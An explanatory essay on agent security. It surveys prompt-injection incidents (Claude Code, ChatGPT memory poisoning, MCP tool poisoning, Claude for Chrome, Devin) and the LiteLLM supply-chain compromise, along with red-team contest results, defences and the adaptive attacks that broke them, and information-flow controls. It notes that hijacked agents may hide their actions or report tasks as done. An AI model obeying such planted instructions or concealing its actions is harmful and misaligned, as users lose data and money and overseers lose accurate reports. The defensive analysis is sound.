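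Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran ping, which can also send data out, without asking. Johann Rehberger found the flaw, Anthropic fixed it in June 2025, and Rehberger published it that August. The weakness lies in approving commands by their usual purpose rather than by everything they can do. A list of approved commands can even help an attacker. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a later flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor, where an attacker could tamper with the agent's environment so that commands on the approved list ran malicious code without an approval prompt.

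### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) identified EchoLeak as a case of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three is open to this kind of data theft.

The theft needs all three: untrusted content to carry the attacker's request to the model, private data worth taking, and an outward channel to deliver it. If the assistant could see only public restaurant pages, a hijacked model could send the attacker only what he could already read. If it read only text that the user wrote, the attacker's request would never reach it. If nothing could leave the system, the model might copy the bank letter into its answer, but only the user would see that answer. This reasoning holds even if the model follows every hostile instruction it reads, so it does not depend on training the model to resist.

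Removing an element completely is hard, however. Microsoft had tried to close the outward channel by limiting Copilot to employees and removing outside links, but the automatic image request reopened it. A name lookup did the same in Claude Code. Untrusted content is no easier to exclude, because a stranger's invitation appears in the same calendar as the user's own appointments.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. An assistant with no way to send data out could still delete the mailbox on a stranger's instructions, and a false account number can misdirect a deposit without exposing any private data. To book the dinner, the assistant needs all three elements at some point, though not necessarily at once. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", as Help Net Security describes it, lets an agent combine any two of the elements without supervision but requires human approval for all three.

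### Planting a false memory

An injection that reaches an agent's long-term memory can affect every later conversation, whereas an ordinary one loses its effect when the conversation ends. Rehberger demonstrated this in 2024 on ChatGPT's Mac app with an attack he called SpAIware. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a malicious document or website could get instructions into the app's "Memories" feature. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, again by loading an invisible image whose address contained the data.

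The attack exposed everything the user typed afterwards, even in conversations unrelated to the malicious page. OpenAI stopped the theft by closing the image route in a September 2024 update, but Rehberger noted at the time that untrusted content could still create memories. A stranger's text could therefore still enter a store that the app treated as a record of the user's own preferences.

A planted memory need not contain an instruction. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint, in which researchers hid text about a fake booking provider in a page that looked like an emergency travel advisory. A travel assistant stored the text as a useful fact and later recommended the provider. This was a proof of concept by a company that sells security products, so it is not evidence that criminals do this regularly. But it shows why such an attack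 would be hard to trace. The user may not ask for travel advice until months later. By then the memory is just a statement that a certain company handles bookings, and the user has no reason to connect it with a page the assistant once visited.

Kim and colleagues classify memory poisoning as an insider attack because they define it as direct manipulation of an agent's memory. In the ChatGPT and Forcepoint cases, an outsider achieved the same result by getting the agent to write to its own memory. The distinction between outsiders and insiders is therefore weaker for any agent that can save what it reads.

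### Malicious tools and add-ons

Many agents get tools from other suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server is a program that offers these tools, whose descriptions go into the model's context window. Kim and colleagues use "tool poisoning" for attacks that put instructions in a tool's name or description, or malicious code in the tool itself. A poisoned description can affect the model even if the user's task never requires that tool.

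A tool can also be harmless when the user installs it and become harmful in a later version. Help Net Security, summarising a 2026 report by the software-security organisation OWASP, describes an MCP server called postmark-mcp. Its supplier released fifteen clean versions before adding one line of code that sent data out. Someone who inspected a clean version before installing it would have found nothing wrong, so approving one version of a tool gives little assurance that the next is safe.

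Outsiders can also take control of an agent through a browser extension. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser. Claude for Chrome waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that a person had clicked. If the user had installed a hostile extension, it could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This would happen silently if the user had also turned on the "Act without asking" mode. The flaw was in the software around the model, which accepted another program's click as the user's, and did not involve the model confusing data with instructions.

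### How a security scanner compromised LiteLLM

Attackers can also replace software that the agent depends on, without going through the model. Dozens of agent frameworks use LiteLLM, an open-source package that gives programs a single way to reach many companies' models. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

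The attack had begun with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Akamai, a cloud and security company, reports that attackers stole an access token by exploiting a badly configured workflow in Trivy's build system. Three weeks later, they used the token to put malicious code into 76 of the 77 version tags of a Trivy component that other projects ran automatically.

LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner as part of its release process. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that this process did not fix the version of Trivy it used, and that all its steps shared one environment, which held the keys for publishing LiteLLM. They believe that the compromised scanner read those keys and that the attackers used them to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

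LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine. The download count also supports it, since 40 minutes at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute would have produced only about 68,000 downloads. The number of downloads doesn't show how many victims there were, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

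Help Net Security reports that the attack lasted three hours and that the compromised LiteLLM package was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. The download figure matches a count by FutureSearch, the company whose engineer discovered the attack, but that count covers only 46 minutes. Help Net Security also writes that people who updated received an autonomous attack bot, whereas LiteLLM and PyPI describe a program that steals credentials and mention no bot. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the incident to a wider campaign by a group known as TeamPCP.

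FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* gives the engineer's account. When he opened Cursor, it started an old MCP server on his computer, and a helper program automatically downloaded the newest LiteLLM, which attackers had uploaded minutes earlier. The attack involved no prompt injection. A mistake in the malware made it launch copies of itself until the machine froze. Without that mistake, he might not have noticed. When he asked Claude to investigate, it first attributed the suspicious code to its own normal way of running commands.

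PyPI and LiteLLM removed the malicious versions. LiteLLM replaced its keys, separated the steps of its release process and published a clean version on 30 March. This could not recover secrets already taken from users' machines, so LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the malicious versions to replace every credential on those machines. The attack did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's official container image, which specified exact versions of its components. PyPI now suggests that programmers wait a few days before installing new releases, except for urgent security fixes.

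### Credentials that open too much

The LiteLLM attack depended at two points on credentials with more power than they needed. Trivy's stolen token still worked three weeks after the theft, and LiteLLM's scanner could read publishing keys it didn't need for scanning. Both broke the principle of least privilege, which is to give a component only the permissions its task needs.

Broad credentials are particularly dangerous in an agent because an attacker can either hijack the agent to use them or steal them and use them without it. A card number stored with the dinner assistant may work at any shop until the bank cancels it. A payment token that works only at one restaurant, for up to 100 dollars, until Friday night, would be worth little to a thief. Access to the mailbox is harder to limit, since anyone who can read password-reset emails may be able to take over other accounts.

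Tools can also grant too much access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Devin, a programming agent with a tool for making a test server reachable from the internet. Instructions on a malicious website led Devin to start a server that exposed its whole file system and then make that server public with the tool. The tool had a legitimate use, but nothing restricted it to the files under test.

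Phone makers can ask developers to declare an app's permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things. Nobody can list a general assistant's permissions as precisely, because each new request changes what it needs. This partly explains why suppliers grant broad access at the outset, but not why an assistant that booked a dinner should still have access to bank letters after the dinner is over.

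### OWASP's ten categories

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The names in the table are OWASP's.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A web page diverts the assistant from booking a table to collecting bank letters |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses a permitted command to leak a key |
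| Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker acts with access that the user gave the agent |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised package or tool becomes part of the agent |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a program that an attacker supplied |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false booking provider enters long-term memory |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | The assistant accepts a forged message from a restaurant's agent |
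| Cascading failures | One wrong booking triggers errors in several connected systems |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | The user approves a payment because the assistant's explanation sounds convincing |
| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose while seeming to work normally |

Help Net Security reports that OWASP connects prompt injection with six of its ten categories of agent risk. The categories overlap because some describe how an attacker gets in, such as through the supply chain, while others describe the result, such as cascading failures. The rogue agent category may not involve an outsider.

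A list like this helps a developer check for forgotten dangers but does not show how one weakness leads to another. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue that classifying threats along a single dimension can hide the path an attack takes. They propose recording which part of the system an attack affects, which boundary it crosses, which security property it violates, and what kind of agent it has been tested on. The ChatGPT attack, for example, crossed the boundary between outside content and the app, changed the memory and violated confidentiality. A developer who looked only under "memory poisoning" might protect the memory and overlook the image request that carried the data out.

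A place on the list also does not indicate how much evidence there is for a threat. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and examined in detail 22 in which researchers carried out attacks and published materials such as code. Those 22 focused on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly against single agents. Less of the work covered attacks that unfold over a long time, exploit the relationship between a person and an agent, or involve complicated groups of agents. Baek and colleagues caution that this pattern in their selection may not hold for the whole field.

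Counts of known flaws don't show how many attempts an attacker would need to hijack a particular agent. Help Net Security, citing OWASP, lists 57 security advisories for n8n, a workflow automation tool, and 22 for Claude Code. A project can have many advisories because it is insecure, because many researchers examine it, or because its developers report flaws openly.

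## How often do attacks succeed, and does training the model stop them?

A hidden instruction on a web page is only an attempted attack. Researchers can test whether a model would follow it, but only an investigation can show whether anyone lost money or data as a result. News reports often present figures for attempts, test results and losses together, although any of the three can rise without the others.

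### What Google found on the open web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold 2 to 3 billion web pages each. A program first picked out pages with familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google then used Gemini to assess the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. The later steps were needed because most pages with such phrases were harmless, and many were research papers or security articles about prompt injection.

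Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners told AI readers to change their tone, and others tried to make assistants recommend their business. One page lured agents to another that streamed endless text. Google found a few attempts to steal data and several commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but most looked like experiments or pranks. It saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

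Detections in the malicious category of Google's scan rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave only the percentage, so the starting number may have been small. The scan counted malicious text on pages, not how many agents obeyed it. It left out most social media and everything behind a login, including the mailboxes through which an attack like EchoLeak arrives. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps, which is a stronger claim than Google's results support.

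Some attempts clearly come from people with something to hide. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts on its hosting platform with hidden instructions meant to mislead its detection systems, rather than anyone's personal assistant.

Confirmed losses are much harder to find. Google's study identifies no victims, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, and the thieves who compromised LiteLLM did not need prompt injection. These cases can't be used to estimate how much prompt injection harms users. They are also weak evidence that the harm is small, because a hijacked assistant may say it completed the task, giving the user no reason to report a problem.

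### Competitions with prizes

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. Each participant wrote an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. To succeed, the email had to be among those the assistant retrieved, get past a defence, and make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. At the hardest level, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email. Participants knew how the defences worked and could try as often as they liked. They could not see the assistant's output, but the contest site showed them which steps had worked.

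In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions succeeded, which is less than 1%. Without the detectors, another 21,400 would have succeeded, so the detectors stopped about seven in eight otherwise successful attacks. At the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat the text classifier, and 17% beat all the defences combined. A persistent team can therefore have a high chance of success even when few submissions succeed.

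Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run larger contests on more kinds of agent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which offered cash prizes for breaking agents in a range of simulated deployments. The contest covered attacks by users as well as injections from outsiders. In one example, a user talks an assistant into disclosing another patient's medical records.

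Its successor, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), concentrated on indirect injection. Gray Swan designed the contest with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, and 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. The agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. An attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

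Participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Many attempts were practice runs that participants didn't submit for judging, and successes made up 12.8% of submissions. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini in all 37.

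Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger. Real attackers usually have to guess both. But successes grew roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign of levelling off, so more attempts would probably have produced more successes. The contest also excluded attacks that unfold over several turns.

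An attacker who beats a strong model can often reuse the attack on other models. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models they tested, while none of the attacks collected against the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. In one template, the attacker told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With only small changes, this template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

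According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026. It has since opened a three-week bug bounty against production agents, meaning the software that companies ship. This should be somewhat less artificial than earlier rounds, in which researchers wrote the start of each conversation beforehand.

### What developers report about their own models

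Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a document that describes how the developer tested the model. The results give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts on an indirect prompt injection benchmark.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
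| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

Single attempts to attack Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. The headline is too strong for that evidence. If 2% of real pages could defeat the agent, a random sample of 129 pages would include none of them about 7% of the time. The test scenarios are also not a random sample of future attacks.

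OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, by rewarding it for finding successful attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the rates from an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card. Direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against its sister models Terra and Luna. Sol had the highest indirect attack rate of the three but was the most robust GPT-5.6 model on the benchmark that Anthropic used, so rankings can reverse between tests even among closely related models.

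OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol. This does not establish how well Astra resists instructions hidden in a web page.

### Two hundred attempts at 1%

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker against one of Anthropic's models, and calls it a meaningful risk. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.99, and the chance that 200 in a row fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

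$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

An attacker would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once by the 69th attempt. Sending 200 emails costs almost nothing, so an attacker could still usually succeed even if the success rate per attempt looks low.

Real attempts are not independent, though, and the true figure can be much lower or higher. One reason is that tasks differ. If 2% of an assistant's tasks have a weakness that an attack exploits half the time, and the rest have none, the average success rate is still 1%. But at least one of 200 attempts on a randomly chosen task now succeeds only about 2% of the time, because repetition doesn't help where there is no weakness. Such differences between tasks always reduce the chance below what the simple formula gives.

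The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that these figures come from coding tasks, and that no attack succeeded when the same model operated a computer with extended thinking, an option that lets it reason at length first.

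LLMail-Inject has a similar pattern. Teams that beat the text classifier needed 89 submissions on average, with a standard deviation of 426. If every submission had the same, independent chance of success, the standard deviation would roughly equal the average, so success was evidently far harder for some combinations of team and level than for others.

An attacker who sees why an email failed can write a better one, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Defenders can also learn from earlier attempts, and block the sender or retrain the model. If an attacker sends an identical email to 200 people who use the same assistant, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together. The average number of victims could be the same as if the attempts were independent, but far more people could be harmed on a single day.

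### Teaching a model whom to obey

Developers try to lower these rates by training the model. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) describes one method, which teaches the model to rank instructions by source. The ranking follows OpenAI's message roles, with text that a tool returns at the bottom. In training examples where the sources conflict, the model learns to respond as if the lower-ranking instruction were absent.

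OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini in this way, and it resisted the attacks in LLMail-Inject better than Microsoft's Phi-3 did. The two models differ in many other respects, so Abdelnabi and colleagues do not claim that the ranking caused the difference. They also found that attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded more often when it read ten emails than when it read two, which may mean that the training becomes less effective as the context gets longer.

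It helps to define what such training is supposed to achieve. Zverev and colleagues attempted this in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2025). They treat a model $g$ as having two inputs, an instruction $s$ and some data $d$. A probe $x$ is a further short instruction, which they add either to the instruction or to the data. The model's separation is the average difference between the two outputs:

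$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,D(\,g(s+x,\;d),\;\; g(s,\;x+d)\,)\,]$$

Here $D$ measures how much two outputs differ. A model that ignores where the probe came from produces similar outputs in both cases and scores low.

The practical measure of this uses probes with easily recognised answers. Suppose the instruction is to summarise a restaurant review and the probe asks for the capital of France. If "Paris" appears in the output, the model answered the probe. The score covers only the probes that the model answers when they are placed in the instruction, and it is the share of those that the model does not answer when they are placed in the data.

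The definition lets researchers compare models, but a good score does not establish that a model is secure. A stray question about Paris does not test whether a model can resist text written to deceive it. Fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist injections, on the benchmark from Zverev and colleagues and on AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues tried attacks from their contest against the same model, 32% succeeded.

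Meta SecAlign is a product of adversarial training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe the main versions. StruQ shows the model an input with an injection and trains it to respond as it would to a clean input. SecAlign gives it pairs of responses, one that serves the user and one that serves the attacker, and trains it to prefer the first. Reinforcement learning instead lets the agent attempt whole tasks and rewards the outcome. He and colleagues write the reward as a product, which in simpler notation is

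$$r = u\,(1-a)$$

where $u$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and $a$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The agent gets a reward only if it does the first without the second. But one that ignores the injection and then gives up gets the same zero as one that emails the bank letter to a stranger, so the reward doesn't indicate which mistake to correct.

### Detectors around and inside the model

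Another approach is to screen what the model reads instead of changing the model. A small model called a text classifier can label incoming text as safe or suspicious. A developer can also ask a large language model to judge the text, which costs more but makes better use of context. TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested, examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. It records them before and after the model reads an email, then applies a weighted sum with a cut-off to the difference to estimate whether the email has diverted the model from the user's task.

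Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran each detector on the contest attacks that had triggered the email tool. The last column gives the average number of submissions a team made in the first phase before it beat the detector.

| Detector | Attacks caught, first phase | Attacks caught, second phase | Submissions before success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 43% | 89 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 76% | 90% | 159 |
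| Language model as judge | 99% | 97% | 506 |

The text classifier did badly because ordinary emails are full of instructions. One successful attack was a friendly note from "Nate", who asked for a confirmation email and promised pizza and beer in return. The note is worded like a real message, but it can be recognized as an attack because the user asked for a summary and the request to send an email came from Nate. A detector could in principle check whom an instruction addresses and whether the user wanted the action, as Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend.

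Combining detectors helped most. In the second phase, no submission succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with every defence in place. But the organisers had changed several defences at once and dropped the two levels in which the assistant searched the mailbox, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that those rates came from testing against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. In their own tests, the attacker knew the defence, had plenty of computing power and could revise the attack.

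The study's automated attacks work in a loop. A program generates an attack, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to generate a better one. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most promising candidates. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model's weights also change. The study also included a contest for human attackers, with more than 500 participants.

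| Defence | What it does | Success of an automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
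| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

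The attack on MELON was adapted to how that defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time, asking only for a summary, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as the result of an injection. The search found an injection that told the agent to ignore the injected instructions when summarising. The agent therefore followed them only when doing the user's task, so there was no matching call for MELON to detect.

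On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Resisting automated attacks is therefore only a minimum requirement for a defense.

The percentages in the table are not comparable with the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's contest, because that figure counts single attempts, while the adaptive search could refine an attack many times. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a 2% success rate against Meta SecAlign, compared with 32% for those from LLMail-Inject and 96% for the adaptive search. All three figures can be correct, but only the last approximates the success of an attacker who has studied the defence and has plenty of time.

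Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence by itself, did not consider the cost of the attacks, and in some cases let the attacker see the detector's confidence score. Their results refute the claim that these defences stop determined attackers. The defences may still help against other attackers, and Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks.

### When more training attacks give a weaker agent

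Research on image classifiers suggested that it is better to generate new attacks throughout training. AI developers now use automated attackers to do this. He et al. asked whether training against an attacker that finds more successful attacks also produces a better-defended agent.

They compared two such attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model on each collection and tested the copies on 40 new tasks, using three kinds of attack they had not been trained on. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-8B, and with both reinforcement learning and supervised training, in which the model learns to copy correct actions. The table gives the number of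 tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of four cases, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. For Llama-8B, the two collections of attacks were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671. So the evidence that a much larger collection can do harm comes mainly from the first row of the table.

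"Harm" here also means a worse result than training on the other collection gave. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B on all 40 tasks. Even the agent that was successfully attacked on 19 of them had therefore improved.

The likely explanation is repetition. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by rewording the trick than by looking for another. Both programs reward variety, but they measure it by the wording or the randomness of the output, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters. He and colleagues sorted the attacks by strategy and found that new strategies soon stopped appearing in both collections. A language model did the sorting and grading,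 so this evidence is only suggestive.

PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own system, gives the attacker an extra reward when an attack succeeds with a new strategy. After agents were trained on the results, attacks that were rewritten over about 250 tries succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time. This is promising, but He and colleagues chose both the defence and the attacks. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well when their creators tested them.

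Adversarial training usually worsens a model's performance on ordinary inputs, and it did here too. Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and 15% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks. PIPETTE largely avoided this loss.

### Why a more robust model is still worth having

Some harmful actions break no rule that anyone could reasonably have written in advance. In Gray Swan's scenario with the contract deadline, the harmful action is marking an email as read, which an assistant that sorts email should be able to do. The dinner assistant may book any restaurant, so it stays within its permissions even when a web page leads it to choose an overpriced one. A spending cap would not block a bad choice that falls under the cap. Detecting these problems requires interpreting the user's request, and in current agents the model is usually the part that does this.

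Robustness also makes attacks take more effort. A team in LLMail-Inject needed nearly six times as many submissions to beat the language-model judge as to beat the text classifier. A more robust model may make the scheme unprofitable for a criminal who sends the same message to thousands of assistants and cannot see which ones obeyed. Most of the malicious pages Google found were crude enough that a well-trained model would probably ignore them.

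The cost argument is weaker against someone who wants one particular mailbox, and automation is making attempts cheaper. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new injections from a list of techniques used in their contest, without revising the ones that failed. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini. Ten worked on GPT-5.2, the stronger model, but an attacker targeting one mailbox needs only one to work.

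Developers no longer promise a complete fix. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". A developer who gives an assistant access to a mailbox and a payment card should therefore choose a robust model and also limit what the assistant can do when an attack succeeds.

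## What can be guaranteed if the model is never trusted?

If some attacks on the model will succeed, the limits on an assistant have to come from software that keeps working when they do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a downloaded program. Rules outside the model determine which of its requests go through. They apply at the action boundary, the points where the agent reads files, runs commands, contacts the network or saves something for later.

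Under this approach, a fooled model is not by itself a security failure. If the assistant requests the user's bank letters and the surrounding software blocks the request, nothing has been violated, whatever caused the request. The rules don't make the assistant accurate or honest, and the position paper explicitly leaves those problems aside.

### The parts that have to work

A system's trusted computing base, or TCB, is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. "Trusted" means that everything else relies on these parts, whether or not they deserve it. For the dinner assistant, the TCB would include the operating system, the sandbox, the written policy and a reference monitor, which checks every requested action against the policy before it happens. The model is outside the TCB, and so are most tools and whatever they return.

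When the model requests a payment of 90 dollars to the restaurant, the reference monitor checks the request against the policy, then passes it to the payment service or refuses it. A least-privilege policy for this errand might allow the assistant to read Friday's calendar and the guests' addresses, write to the guests and the restaurant, and make one payment of up to 100 dollars. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, note that most policies refuse anything they do not list. The errand policy would therefore block a search for bank letters even though no rule specifically forbids it.

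Complete mediation means the monitor checks every request. It cannot rely on an approval from five minutes ago, because circumstances may have changed. A monitor that checks outgoing emails but not web requests does not meet this requirement, because web addresses can also carry data out. The TCB must also resist tampering, because a spending limit offers no protection if the assistant can edit the file that holds it.

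Least privilege controls what the assistant can reach, while secure information flow controls where information may go after the assistant has read it for a good reason. The position paper analyses eleven real attacks, all of which violated secure information flow and six of which also violated least privilege.

### An invoice and a bank balance

Suppose the restaurant emails an invoice for the 90-dollar deposit. The user tells the assistant to pay it if there is enough money in the account, and then to confirm by email. The assistant has to read both the invoice and the bank balance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how labels on the invoice and the balance can determine which actions the assistant may take next.

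Each label has two parts. Integrity is untrusted (U) if an outsider could have written the data and trusted (T) otherwise. Confidentiality is low (L) for public data and high (H) for secrets.

| Item | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | T | L |
| The invoice | U | L |
| The bank balance | T | H |
| Whatever the model writes after reading all three | U | H |

The last row follows from a rule called the join, written $\sqcup$, which takes the more restrictive value of each part. For the invoice and the balance, it gives

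$$(U, L) \sqcup (T, H) = (U, H)$$

The model's next output might follow an instruction in the invoice and might contain the balance, so it inherits the invoice's "untrusted" label and the balance's "confidential" label.

Costa and colleagues then apply two policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if everything that influenced it is trusted. Information may leave through a channel only if everyone who receives it is allowed to read it. The reference monitor blocks the payment because a stranger's email influenced it, and blocks the confirmation email under both policies. This is a nuisance if the invoice is genuine. But an invoice with a hidden request for the user's current balance would get the same labels and also be refused, so the monitor blocks the attack without having to detect it.

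The assistant next tries to tell the guests that dinner is at eight. The message is harmless, but the model wrote it after reading the invoice and the balance, and no one can yet reliably tell which inputs influenced which words. The monitor therefore has to label it (U, H) and block it too. Before long, everything the assistant produces carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything, a problem known as label explosion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests a possible remedy: remove an input, run the model again and see whether its actions change.

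Controlled exceptions can make the assistant useful again. Declassification releases a specified piece of secret information, and endorsement lets specified untrusted data count as trusted for one purpose. For the invoice, they could work as follows:

1. The scaffold stores the invoice and the balance without showing either to the model that plans the task.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns only an amount and an account number.
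3. Ordinary code checks that the user has already saved this account number for the restaurant and that the amount is at most 100 dollars. If so, the policy endorses the payment details.
4. Ordinary code compares the amount with the balance and returns yes or no. The policy declassifies that one answer.
5. The planning model reads "yes", requests the payment and writes to the restaurant.

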